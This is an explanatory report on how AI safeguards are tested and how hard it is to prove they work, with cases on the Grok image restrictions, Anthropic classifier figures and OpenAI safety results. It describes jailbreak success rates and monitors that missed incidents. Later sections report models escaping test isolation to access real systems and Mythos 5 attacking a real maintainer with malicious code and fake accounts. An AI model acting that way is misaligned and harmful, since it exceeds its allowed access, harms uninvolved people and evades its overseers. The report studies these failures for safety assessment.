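# Demonstrating that AI risk mitigations work over time

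## AI risk mitigations and how they are tested

An AI risk mitigation is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Some mitigations are technical measures inside or around a model, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a crime. Engineers usually call these safeguards. Other mitigations are organizational, such as requiring a committee to approve a new model before the company releases it. Auditors use the term "control" for any mitigation that they can inspect and test.

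Most of the public evidence concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Students, chemists and fraudsters all use the same model, so its developer cannot make it safe by narrowing its purpose and has to find ways to block harmful uses while allowing harmless ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) broadly surveys research on these methods, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

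"Mitigation" can mean a measure that reduces a risk or one that is only intended to. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", which, read literally, covers only measures that work. But the paper includes measures because of their intended purpose. It collects 831 of them from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and does not assess whether any of them reduced a risk.

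### The main kinds of mitigation

Before training a model, a developer can run an automated filter over the training data to delete documents that describe how to make weapons, so that the model doesn't help people make them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two limits to this in its account of its members' practice. First, research on pathogens could help an attacker but also helps vaccine developers, so broad filtering makes the model worse at legitimate science. Second, a model can acquire a dangerous ability from a combination of documents that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

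Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of the information it has learned in place. Developers write examples of good replies to bad requests, such as a polite refusal to explain how to build a bomb, and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to compare answers and train the model towards the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the information remains, the protection can be shallow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers have undone it with very little effort, sometimes using a few dozen training examples. Too much refusal training makes a model decline ordinary medical questions.

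Classifiers are models, separate from the main model, that label text as harmful or harmless. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, an input classifier can block the question before the main model receives it, and an output classifier can check the answer as it appears and cut it off midway. A general language model instructed to judge each message is the cheapest classifier to set up, but it adds cost and delay to every exchange. A developer can instead train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but runs faster. A probe costs even less to run. It is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its words, and developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

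Access controls determine who may use a model and in what form. A developer might give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens freely and give the public a more restricted one. Developers can also limit what the model itself can access. AI agents are systems that take actions such as editing files or sending messages, and developers often run them in a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no connection to the outside world.

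After release, the company can monitor use. For example, automated tools might flag an account that keeps asking about attacks on power stations, and a member of staff then reads the exchanges and closes the account. Staff can also search records of past use for patterns that the classifiers missed. This monitoring reduces users' privacy, because somebody keeps what they wrote and may read it.

Organisational measures govern the people who build and sell the system. In a release review, for example, managers and safety staff read the test results before launch and can delay it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document that sets out which test results should trigger which precautions. Most measures in the written guidance are of this general type. Of the 831 that Saeri and colleagues collected, 295 concern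 operational processes, 248 governance and oversight, and 171 transparency, while only 101, or 12%, are technical and security measures. They caution that how often a measure appears does not show how important or widely adopted it is. Still, these proportions make it harder to prove that mitigations work, because the usual tests suit a filter far better than a board committee or a whistleblower policy.

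How a developer releases a model determines which of these measures it can use. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine. The developer then cannot monitor conversations or close accounts. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that stay with such a model. For models that stay on a company's own servers, developers generally use several mitigations at once, hoping that one will stop what another misses.

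### The vocabulary of testing, on one example

Suppose a shop selling cleaning products puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about stains and surfaces. The owners worry that someone will use it to learn how to make a poisonous gas, so they add a classifier to filter out dangerous questions.

Before testing the filter, the owners need a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. It might describe someone with no training in chemistry who has an ordinary account and spends one free evening typing questions into the chatbot. A fair test would match that description. A filter that stops this amateur may not stop a chemist with a month to spare, and the owners wouldn't find that out by testing only with amateurs.

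Suppose testers now send 200 dangerous requests and 10 of them get a useful answer. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a safeguard under stated conditions, is 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, a person who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 40% of the time, so readers need to know whether a rate counts attempts or attackers. The second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past the safeguards of real models about half the time. The data covered major models released up to July 2025, and the rate had been falling.

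A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks work on one request or a few, but a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. If one of the shop's ten failures were a universal jailbreak, the 5% would badly understate the danger, because anyone who learned of it could reuse it on almost any question.

The testers also send 1,000 ordinary customer questions, and the filter blocks 30 of them, including one from a parent who wants to know which products to store apart. These are false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Even a 3% false positive rate can be a problem when dangerous questions are rare. If one question in 10,000 is dangerous, the filter will block about 300 harmless questions for every dangerous one it receives. The owners can loosen the filter, but then more dangerous requests will get through. An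 attack success rate therefore means little without the false positive rate beside it, since a filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero.

The owners most want to know the residual risk, which is the risk that remains given how well the mitigations actually work. The 5% is only one part of that estimate. The owners would also have to estimate how many people will try, how long those people will persist, whether the chatbot's answer would help them more than a web search would, and how much harm would follow. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts at such estimates, which combine test data on how hard a safeguard is to defeat with experts' guesses about the number, skill and motivation of potential attackers. Those guesses are much harder to check than the test data.

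### The main ways of testing

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. For example, a developer can give the same 1,000 harmful requests to each new version of a model and record how many it refuses. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between models. But because the tasks don't change, most models may eventually score near the top, and the benchmark then no longer separates good safeguards from poor ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly identify certain tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use, which makes a good score weaker evidence of good behavior.

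A red team consists of people or programs that a company pays or invites to try to defeat a safeguard, so that the company can find weaknesses before an attacker does. Red-teamers can change their approach as they go, which a fixed set of questions does not allow, but this also makes their results hard to reproduce. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools they may use. Bengio and colleagues stress that a team's failure to find a flaw does not show that the risk is low. Saeri and colleagues found that different frameworks use "red teaming" for different activities by different people, so a company that reports having "red-teamed" a model discloses little unless it also says who did it, for how long and with what access.

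In a bug bounty, the company publishes rules and a scale of payments, and pays anyone who reports a genuine weakness. This brings in people and ideas that a hired team would lack. Bounties are better at finding flaws than at measuring how common they are, because they produce a list of successful attempts. Calculating a success rate would require the company to record the failed attempts too.

To find out what a safeguard contributes, testers compare the same system without it ("pre-mitigation") and with it ("post-mitigation"). In the shop example, the chatbot answered 10 of 200 dangerous requests, or 5%, with the filter on. If it answers 180 with the filter off, the filter accounts for 170 blocked answers. If it answers only 12, the filter accounts for just two, because the underlying model was already refusing nearly everything. The post-mitigation figure is 5% in both cases, so a company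 that publishes only that figure shows how the whole system performed on the test but not how much each part contributed. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to make the comparison, since it requires a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

Once the system is in use, monitoring also serves as a test. Staff can track how often the filter fires, how sophisticated the attacks are becoming and how often an intervention succeeds. These numbers come from real users with real motives, which laboratory tests cannot reproduce. However, staff can count only the misuse they detect. If blocked requests fall by half, staff cannot tell from the count alone whether fewer people are attempting misuse or more of them are getting past the filter.

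Developers run such tests on single safeguards and on the whole system. Testing one part at a time makes faults easier to locate, while testing the whole system can expose failures that arise only when parts that work on their own interact. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the findings may depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real use, including limits on how fast users can send requests. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that the results err on the side of caution.

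### Who makes the claims and who relies on them

Developers make most of the claims that mitigations work. They publish these claims in system cards, which are documents that accompany a model and describe its training, tests and limits. Some developers now assemble the claims into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers also rely on their own claims when they decide whether to release a model.

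A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work, both relies on safety claims and makes them. A cleaning shop with a chatbot, for example, relies on the developer's statement that the model refuses dangerous requests, and then assures its customers that the chatbot is safe. The developer probably never tested the model with a shop's customers. Auditors review whether an organisation or a system meets a standard, and buyers, insurers and regulators may rely on their opinion. Governments use test results when they write rules or respond to a new model, and some run their own tests. Most of the public relies on all these groups without reading anything they publish.

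The developers with the best evidence about AI risk mitigations also sell the systems that use them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information private, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test their systems and how well different mitigations work.

### The state of the evidence

In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that "effectiveness varies across time and applications". This is partly because companies build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically. The models, the understanding of how they work and attackers' methods also keep changing. Limited checking by organisations adds to the uncertainty. The update cites an OECD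 analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

The full report of February 2026 reached much the same view. Bengio and colleagues considered it a major difficulty for policymakers that so little is known about how well safeguards work in the many different ways people use general-purpose AI. They called for research on how mitigations perform for different communities and for smaller firms. Some safeguards may still work well. The report rates input and output filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks defeat them.

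The November text seems to be the latest of the short updates. *Second key update* (2025), a page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised in June 2026, lists only two since January 2025. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026 by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two assessments are not wholly independent.

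The panel's warning is also the bolder claim. To confirm that safeguards are falling behind, and by how much, someone would have to measure their real-world performance on a common scale over several years. Bengio and colleagues had observed in November that such shared metrics were scarce.

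## The difference between having a control and having one that works

A company that says it has a safeguard may mean that it has written the safeguard into a policy, that it has installed it, that it has records showing the safeguard ran as designed throughout some period, or that it has evidence the safeguard reduced harm. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

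### Four claims and the evidence for each

Suppose the owners of the cleaning shop have a policy stating that a filter checks every question to their chatbot for danger. An assessor can confirm that the policy exists by reading it, much as outside groups read companies' safety frameworks to score them. But reading the policy doesn't show whether anyone ever switched the filter on.

To find out whether the owners installed the filter, the assessor has to examine the chatbot itself. This could mean reading its settings, sending it a dangerous question and checking whether the filter blocks the reply. The result holds for that version of the chatbot on that day.

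To check whether the filter ran as designed from January to June, the assessor would need logs showing that every message passed through it, and a list of outages and changes to the settings. If a software update disconnected the filter for nine days in March, an assessor who tested it only on June 1 would find nothing wrong.

The strongest claim is that fewer people came to harm than would have without the filter. A filter can run for six months without a fault and make no difference, perhaps because the underlying model already refused the same questions, or because anyone who was refused found the answer on another website. To support this claim, the owners need to compare what happened with the filter to what would have happened without it.

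Computer security assessors have long used a similar scale. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a process for managing security risk in computer systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that an assessor should determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The first two phrases correspond closely to a control that is installed and one that runs as designed. NIST defines the outcome in the third as meeting the security and privacy requirements for the system and the organisation, so a control can produce it without reducing harm. If the shop's requirement is to block questions that name any of 50 chemicals, a filter that does so produces the desired outcome even if customers can get the same help by describing a chemical without naming it.

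In a SOC 2 examination, an independent auditor reviews a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, so that its customers don't each have to inspect them. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls as of a specific date, while a Type 2 report adds an opinion on their operating effectiveness, according to the accounting firm Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*. A Type 2 report usually covers 12 months, though the period can range from six to 18, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by Wolf & Company, another accounting firm. The auditor tests a random sample from across the period rather than checking every day, as Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains.

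Sampling works well when anyone can see whether the control did its job. If a policy requires a manager to approve each new account, the auditor can pick 40 accounts and look for 40 approvals. An AI filter is harder to audit this way. The auditor could confirm that the filter processed all 40 sampled messages and still not know whether it judged them correctly, because checking its judgments requires someone who can recognise a dangerous answer. So a clean Type 2 report, which covers the filter's design and its operation over the audit period, might not show how often the filter misjudged messages.

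### A sealed test environment that was online

The AI company Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. In one type of test, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that protect its public products, to measure what the underlying model can do. The main control is isolation. The practice network should have no internet connection, so that the model cannot attack anyone real.

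In July 2026 Anthropic found that this control had been missing from some of its tests. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In the most serious case, the model accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. An outside testing partner, Irregular, ran the environments in all three cases. The models were told in their written instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew this until the review.

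This case suggests that even the presence of a control can be hard to show. The isolation existed on paper, and two expert organisations believed that it existed in practice. In a later assessment, from September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it because the AI agent that selected the records to examine had left some out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no further cases of similar severity.

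The isolation had therefore failed about six months before anyone noticed. The organisations that Anthropic was able to reach after its first search had not detected the intrusions either. Anyone judging the control by complaints or alarms during those months would have seen none, and so could not have told it from a working control.

Fairly ordinary checks would have exposed the fault. Anthropic listed testing every route to the internet before the exercises began, watching the logs in real time and reading the records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model under test try to escape, under close human supervision, and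 report back if it succeeds. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment ("you have no internet access"), which may be false.

The models' safety training was a second control in these tests. Unlike the isolation, which was never properly installed, it was in place throughout, but it did not prevent the harm. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of the incident while editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when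 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Anthropic also tested whether its other safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The filters on a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and new monitors that can halt a model in real time reliably caught them. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. These replays are useful, but Anthropic built some of the monitors in response to the incidents, and catching a known failure is much easier than catching a new one.

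### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has a public account that replies to posts on the social network X, and people can also use it privately through a website and an app. Starting in late December 2025, users asked the public account to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes. Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

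X already had controls on paper. European Union law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and to reduce them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls for it as "managed". According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, X had listed several such controls, including one that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so this control could work as designed and still miss it.

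On January 14, 2026, X announced restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Nine journalists then tested the restrictions for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, stating in many requests that the person had not consented. Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts between January 14 and 16, and in 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, according to the full results in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. When the journalists gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined.

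The drop from 82% to 67% between the two batches is weak evidence that the restrictions were beginning to work. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything in between. The first batch also began on the day of the announcement, so some of those attempts may have come before the restrictions took effect.

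The failed attempts cannot all be counted as successes for the safeguard either. Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 of the 98 attempts, but it returned a message describing the request as inappropriate in only seven of those. In the others, it sometimes gave no reply or a generic error, or generated pictures of different people. Some of these outcomes may have been caused by ordinary faults rather than the safeguard.

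The restrictions seem to have had more effect on X itself. Reuters found that the public account no longer produced as many sexualised images, while the private chatbot continued to make them. X had announced a block on such images in public posts, with further limits in places where they are illegal, so a careful reader might have expected some of this difference. It would not do much to reassure someone whose photograph a stranger alters in private. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had left the private chatbot unrestricted or had installed a restriction that failed.

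A single test is even less informative. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that when a journalist tried one prompt on January 20, Grok refused it and returned a statement that xAI had put content blocks in place. If Grok were still complying with two-thirds of such requests, a single prompt would have a one-in-three chance of being refused. The statement was also weak evidence, because a chatbot can generate false statements about its own safeguards.

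X's age checks are a simpler case of a control that was installed but did not always work as designed. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that under specific conditions, some pornography behind X's age gates remained visible to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) treats this as separate from the reports about Grok. As of October 14, 2026, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke its duties on illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* announced a parallel inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform.

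### What a claim of effectiveness has to specify

The claim "The restrictions on Grok work" is too vague to test. To make such a claim testable, a company has to state the threat, the baseline for comparison, the measure, the threshold that counts as success and the period the claim covers. If any of these is missing, very different results can count as evidence for the same claim.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against people who might use its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main safeguard was a set of input and output classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives four quite different blocking rates for the same classifiers, each measured on a different set of questions. A case counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the answer.

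| Test set | What it contains | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Public test questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | Virology questions, leaving out some clearly hazardous information | 72.3% |
| Internal trial | Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Jailbreak set | 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |

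WMDP and VCT leave out the most dangerous questions, since publishing them could help an attacker. Many of the remaining questions are ones that a biology student might ask, so the top row does not mean that a third of dangerous requests got through. Anthropic did not expect to block all the remaining questions, and a classifier that did would probably obstruct a good deal of legitimate science. A higher score on these two sets is therefore not always better.

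The 100% and 99.7% figures are more relevant because they come from material much closer to the threat Anthropic had in mind, but they cover less than they seem to. Anthropic wrote or selected the questions itself, and the 10,000 prompts are variations on only 25 questions, so they amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. All the jailbreaks were already known. About 30 prompts got through, and the published figure does not show whether these were scattered failures or repeated successes of a single jailbreak.

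A fifth result shows how much a control's apparent effectiveness depends on the choice of measure. Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers on a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty. The earlier version blocked 93.1% and the new one 98.3%, which cut the share getting through by about three quarters. Yet in thousands of hours of red-teaming the earlier version, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, the attack that worried Anthropic most. The share of individual attacks blocked therefore can't replace resistance to universal jailbreaks as a measure, or the reverse.

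In its report, Anthropic specified the threat in some detail, focusing on people with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged weaker protection against someone who needs only a little help. Its baseline is a world in which attackers have the tools available in 2023, and it counts only the harm that advanced AI adds to that world. If attackers today could switch to another company's model, a comparison with today's world would show a smaller benefit from the same safeguard. As for the period, Anthropic committed to reviewing its whole argument at least once a year.

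The threshold is the least precise part. Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which it interpreted as placing "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It explained that nobody could yet put a well-grounded number on the risk, which is a fair reason for using words instead. But the same company wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had complied.

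### Reporting results with and without the safeguards

A blocking rate also doesn't show what the model could do if the safeguard failed. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that AI companies should always report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. In their view, pre-mitigation results show how bad things could get if someone removed the safeguards, found an unexpected way around them or stole the model. Post-mitigation results show whether the safeguards hold when people try to misuse the model.

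The two numbers can support different conclusions. A model may look safe after mitigation only because it knows too little to be dangerous. Its developer might then put the same untested safeguards on a more capable successor. Good post-mitigation results also don't show how much damage a single failure could do.

Bowen and colleagues tested the idea on four released models. To estimate capability, they used chemistry questions from WMDP that were mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied less than 15% of the time, so a reader with only the post-mitigation results would have rated them about equally safe. But o1 answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 45% for Gemini, so a successful jailbreak of o1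 would probably have been more useful to an attacker. The most worrying of the four was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which matched o1 on the chemistry questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests.

Bowen and colleagues point out that their exercise demonstrates the method and is not a safety assessment of the four models. They chose arbitrary cut-offs for high capability and high compliance. They also had no access to versions without safeguards, so their "before" and "after" figures came from the same public models. This is partly why they want government institutes to have access to the unprotected versions.

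Both sets of results together are not enough to determine the residual risk, which also depends on who attempts misuse and what else they could use. Producing both is also risky, because it requires running the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of this kind, and Anthropic noted that such tests are safe only in an environment that is actually contained.

### Why proof is harder than presence

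The two cases point to a more general argument, which rests on four premises.

The first is that a claim of reduced harm is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe the same users in the same month both with and without a control. In AI Forensics' sample of images from Grok's public account, 53% showed people in minimal clothing between December 25 and January 1. By January 13 and 14, the share had fallen below 10%. It had already fallen when X announced restrictions on January 14. X had limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9 and may have made other, unannounced changes. Musk had also warned users that they would face consequences for illegal content, and several governments had opened investigations. Any of these could have reduced the number of images. By contrast, an inspector could establish that X had installed a restriction without knowing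 what users would have done in its absence.

The second premise is that the claim covers situations that nobody has tested. Before releasing its models, Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly badly in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even a test designed around a known failure differs from the event it imitates, and Anthropic is accordingly cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

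Third, some threats come from people who react to the control. AI Forensics found that Grok users could get around the restrictions on X by going to Grok's own website. If some did, the fall in images on X would overstate the fall in images overall. Counting only where a control operates tends to miss the people it diverts. This isn't true of every mitigation, since a customer who asks a careless question about bleach isn't trying to defeat the filter.

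The fourth premise is that people usually want to know whether a safeguard will work in the future, such as when a company is deciding whether to release a model or a shop is deciding whether to keep using it. All the evidence comes from the past, and often from a slightly different system. The largest red-teaming exercise in Anthropic's 2025 report tested earlier classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. The classifiers Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

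If all four premises hold, even a thorough inspection of a control cannot establish that it reduces harm. The assessor also has to make assumptions about the missing comparison, the untested situations, the reactions of opponents and the stability of the system, any of which could be wrong. Showing that a control is present requires none of these assumptions, although the open internet connection shows that even presence takes careful checking.

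Showing that a control doesn't work can be much easier than showing that it exists or that it works. Nine journalists used 98 prompts to show that xAI's restrictions did not reliably stop Grok from sexualising photographs of real people, and they did not have to know what xAI had installed. If all 98 prompts had failed, the journalists would have learned much less, because other users might still have got past the restrictions with better prompts or more patience.

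### Two objections

One objection is that some controls can be verified by construction, meaning that their design rules out the bad outcome. For example, a computer with no network hardware cannot attack a website. An inspector can confirm that the hardware is missing by opening the case, without running 10,000 attacks or guessing how clever the next attacker will be. Showing that such a control is present comes close to showing that it works, at least for the one outcome its design excludes.

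This is a good objection, and it narrows the argument. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a proper check of the connections would have shown that they were not isolated. If a company can use a physical or logical barrier instead of a safeguard that usually works, it probably should, partly because the barrier is much easier to assess.

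However, few barriers are as simple as missing hardware. Most isolation depends on software, which can have flaws its designers don't know about. The OpenAI models that escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, so an inspector who compared that environment with its specification might have found nothing wrong. A check also applies only to the configuration examined, which is why Anthropic now wants it repeated before every evaluation. Many harms have no barrier of this kind. For example, a model that is useful to biologists has to discuss biology, and no physical or software barrier separates its helpful answers from dangerous ones.

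The second objection is that full proof is unnecessary. Companies and governments routinely act on incomplete evidence, and waiting for certainty would mean never using a beneficial system. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 2025 report. It rejected a requirement that its safeguards be 100% effective, arguing that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits and could divert effort from other work that reduces risk.

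The objection is right that certainty isn't required. A safeguard that stops half of all abusive images prevents a great deal of harm, and its owner can justify using it without proving anything about the other half. But that leaves open how much evidence is enough, and a company that never decides can call almost any result good enough. The answer should also depend on the stakes, since stopping half may be a worthwhile improvement for abusive images but far too little for help with a biological weapon.

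In one place Anthropic did make a prediction that could be tested. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. The forecast covers only one kind of attack and leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. But someone could count the days, and a total of 150 in a year would show that the safeguards had fallen short of the prediction.

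## Whether a safeguard that passes its tests works in other situations

Suppose the cleaning shop's filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests in a test, and the owners conclude that it will block about 95% of those their customers send. They are assuming that the test requests resemble the real ones, that the chatbot they tested is the one customers use, and that it behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The test alone can't confirm any of this. The 95% figure may be accurate for short questions typed in English but badly wrong for a customer who uploads a photograph of a label or has been chatting for two hours.

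### Whether the test questions resemble real ones

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that developers' pre-release tests mostly use prompts written or chosen for their difficulty. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often a safeguard will fail in use, because real users bring a different mix of languages, topics and conversation lengths.

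The best-documented gap is in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A test that uses only single messages would miss this later failure.

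OpenAI has since published two sets of results. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test made of long conversations in which the model was especially likely to fail, and estimated that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but did not give the starting rates. If the 50% means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, that rate cannot have started above 67%, so the May cases were probably much harder than the October ones. None of these figures shows how reliable the safeguards are in an average long conversation.

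The May update also covered danger that builds up across separate conversations, where a request looks harmless unless the system has a record of what the user wrote last week. ChatGPT can now draw on short notes about earlier warning signs. Testers who examine one conversation at a time would miss this danger, however long each conversation was.

OpenAI's October figures allow a rough comparison between a hard test and real use. The table shows the share of answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines on its automated tests before and after a GPT-5 update, and OpenAI's estimate of the improvement among real users.

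| Subject | Poor answers on the hard test | Fall on the hard test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test correctly showed an improvement in all three areas, but overstated it in two. The estimates from real use are also uncertain, because these conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests do not represent average traffic.

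A similar gap could appear between languages. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and if nearly all of them are in English, a high score on English questions is weak evidence that it works in Portuguese. The shop's owners could translate their test questions, but the translations may lack the slang and spelling mistakes of real Portuguese questions.

Safeguards can also differ between versions of a product, as they did between Grok's public account and its private chatbot. OpenAI applies stronger blocking to minors and logged-out users, so testers using an adult's account may get answers that ChatGPT would withhold from those users.

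Agents can behave very differently when carrying out tasks than when answering questions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a practice hacking exercise. This was separate from the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

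AISI researchers then replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

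After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model understood the limits, but it did not respect them when it had a task to finish. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though in three of them the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

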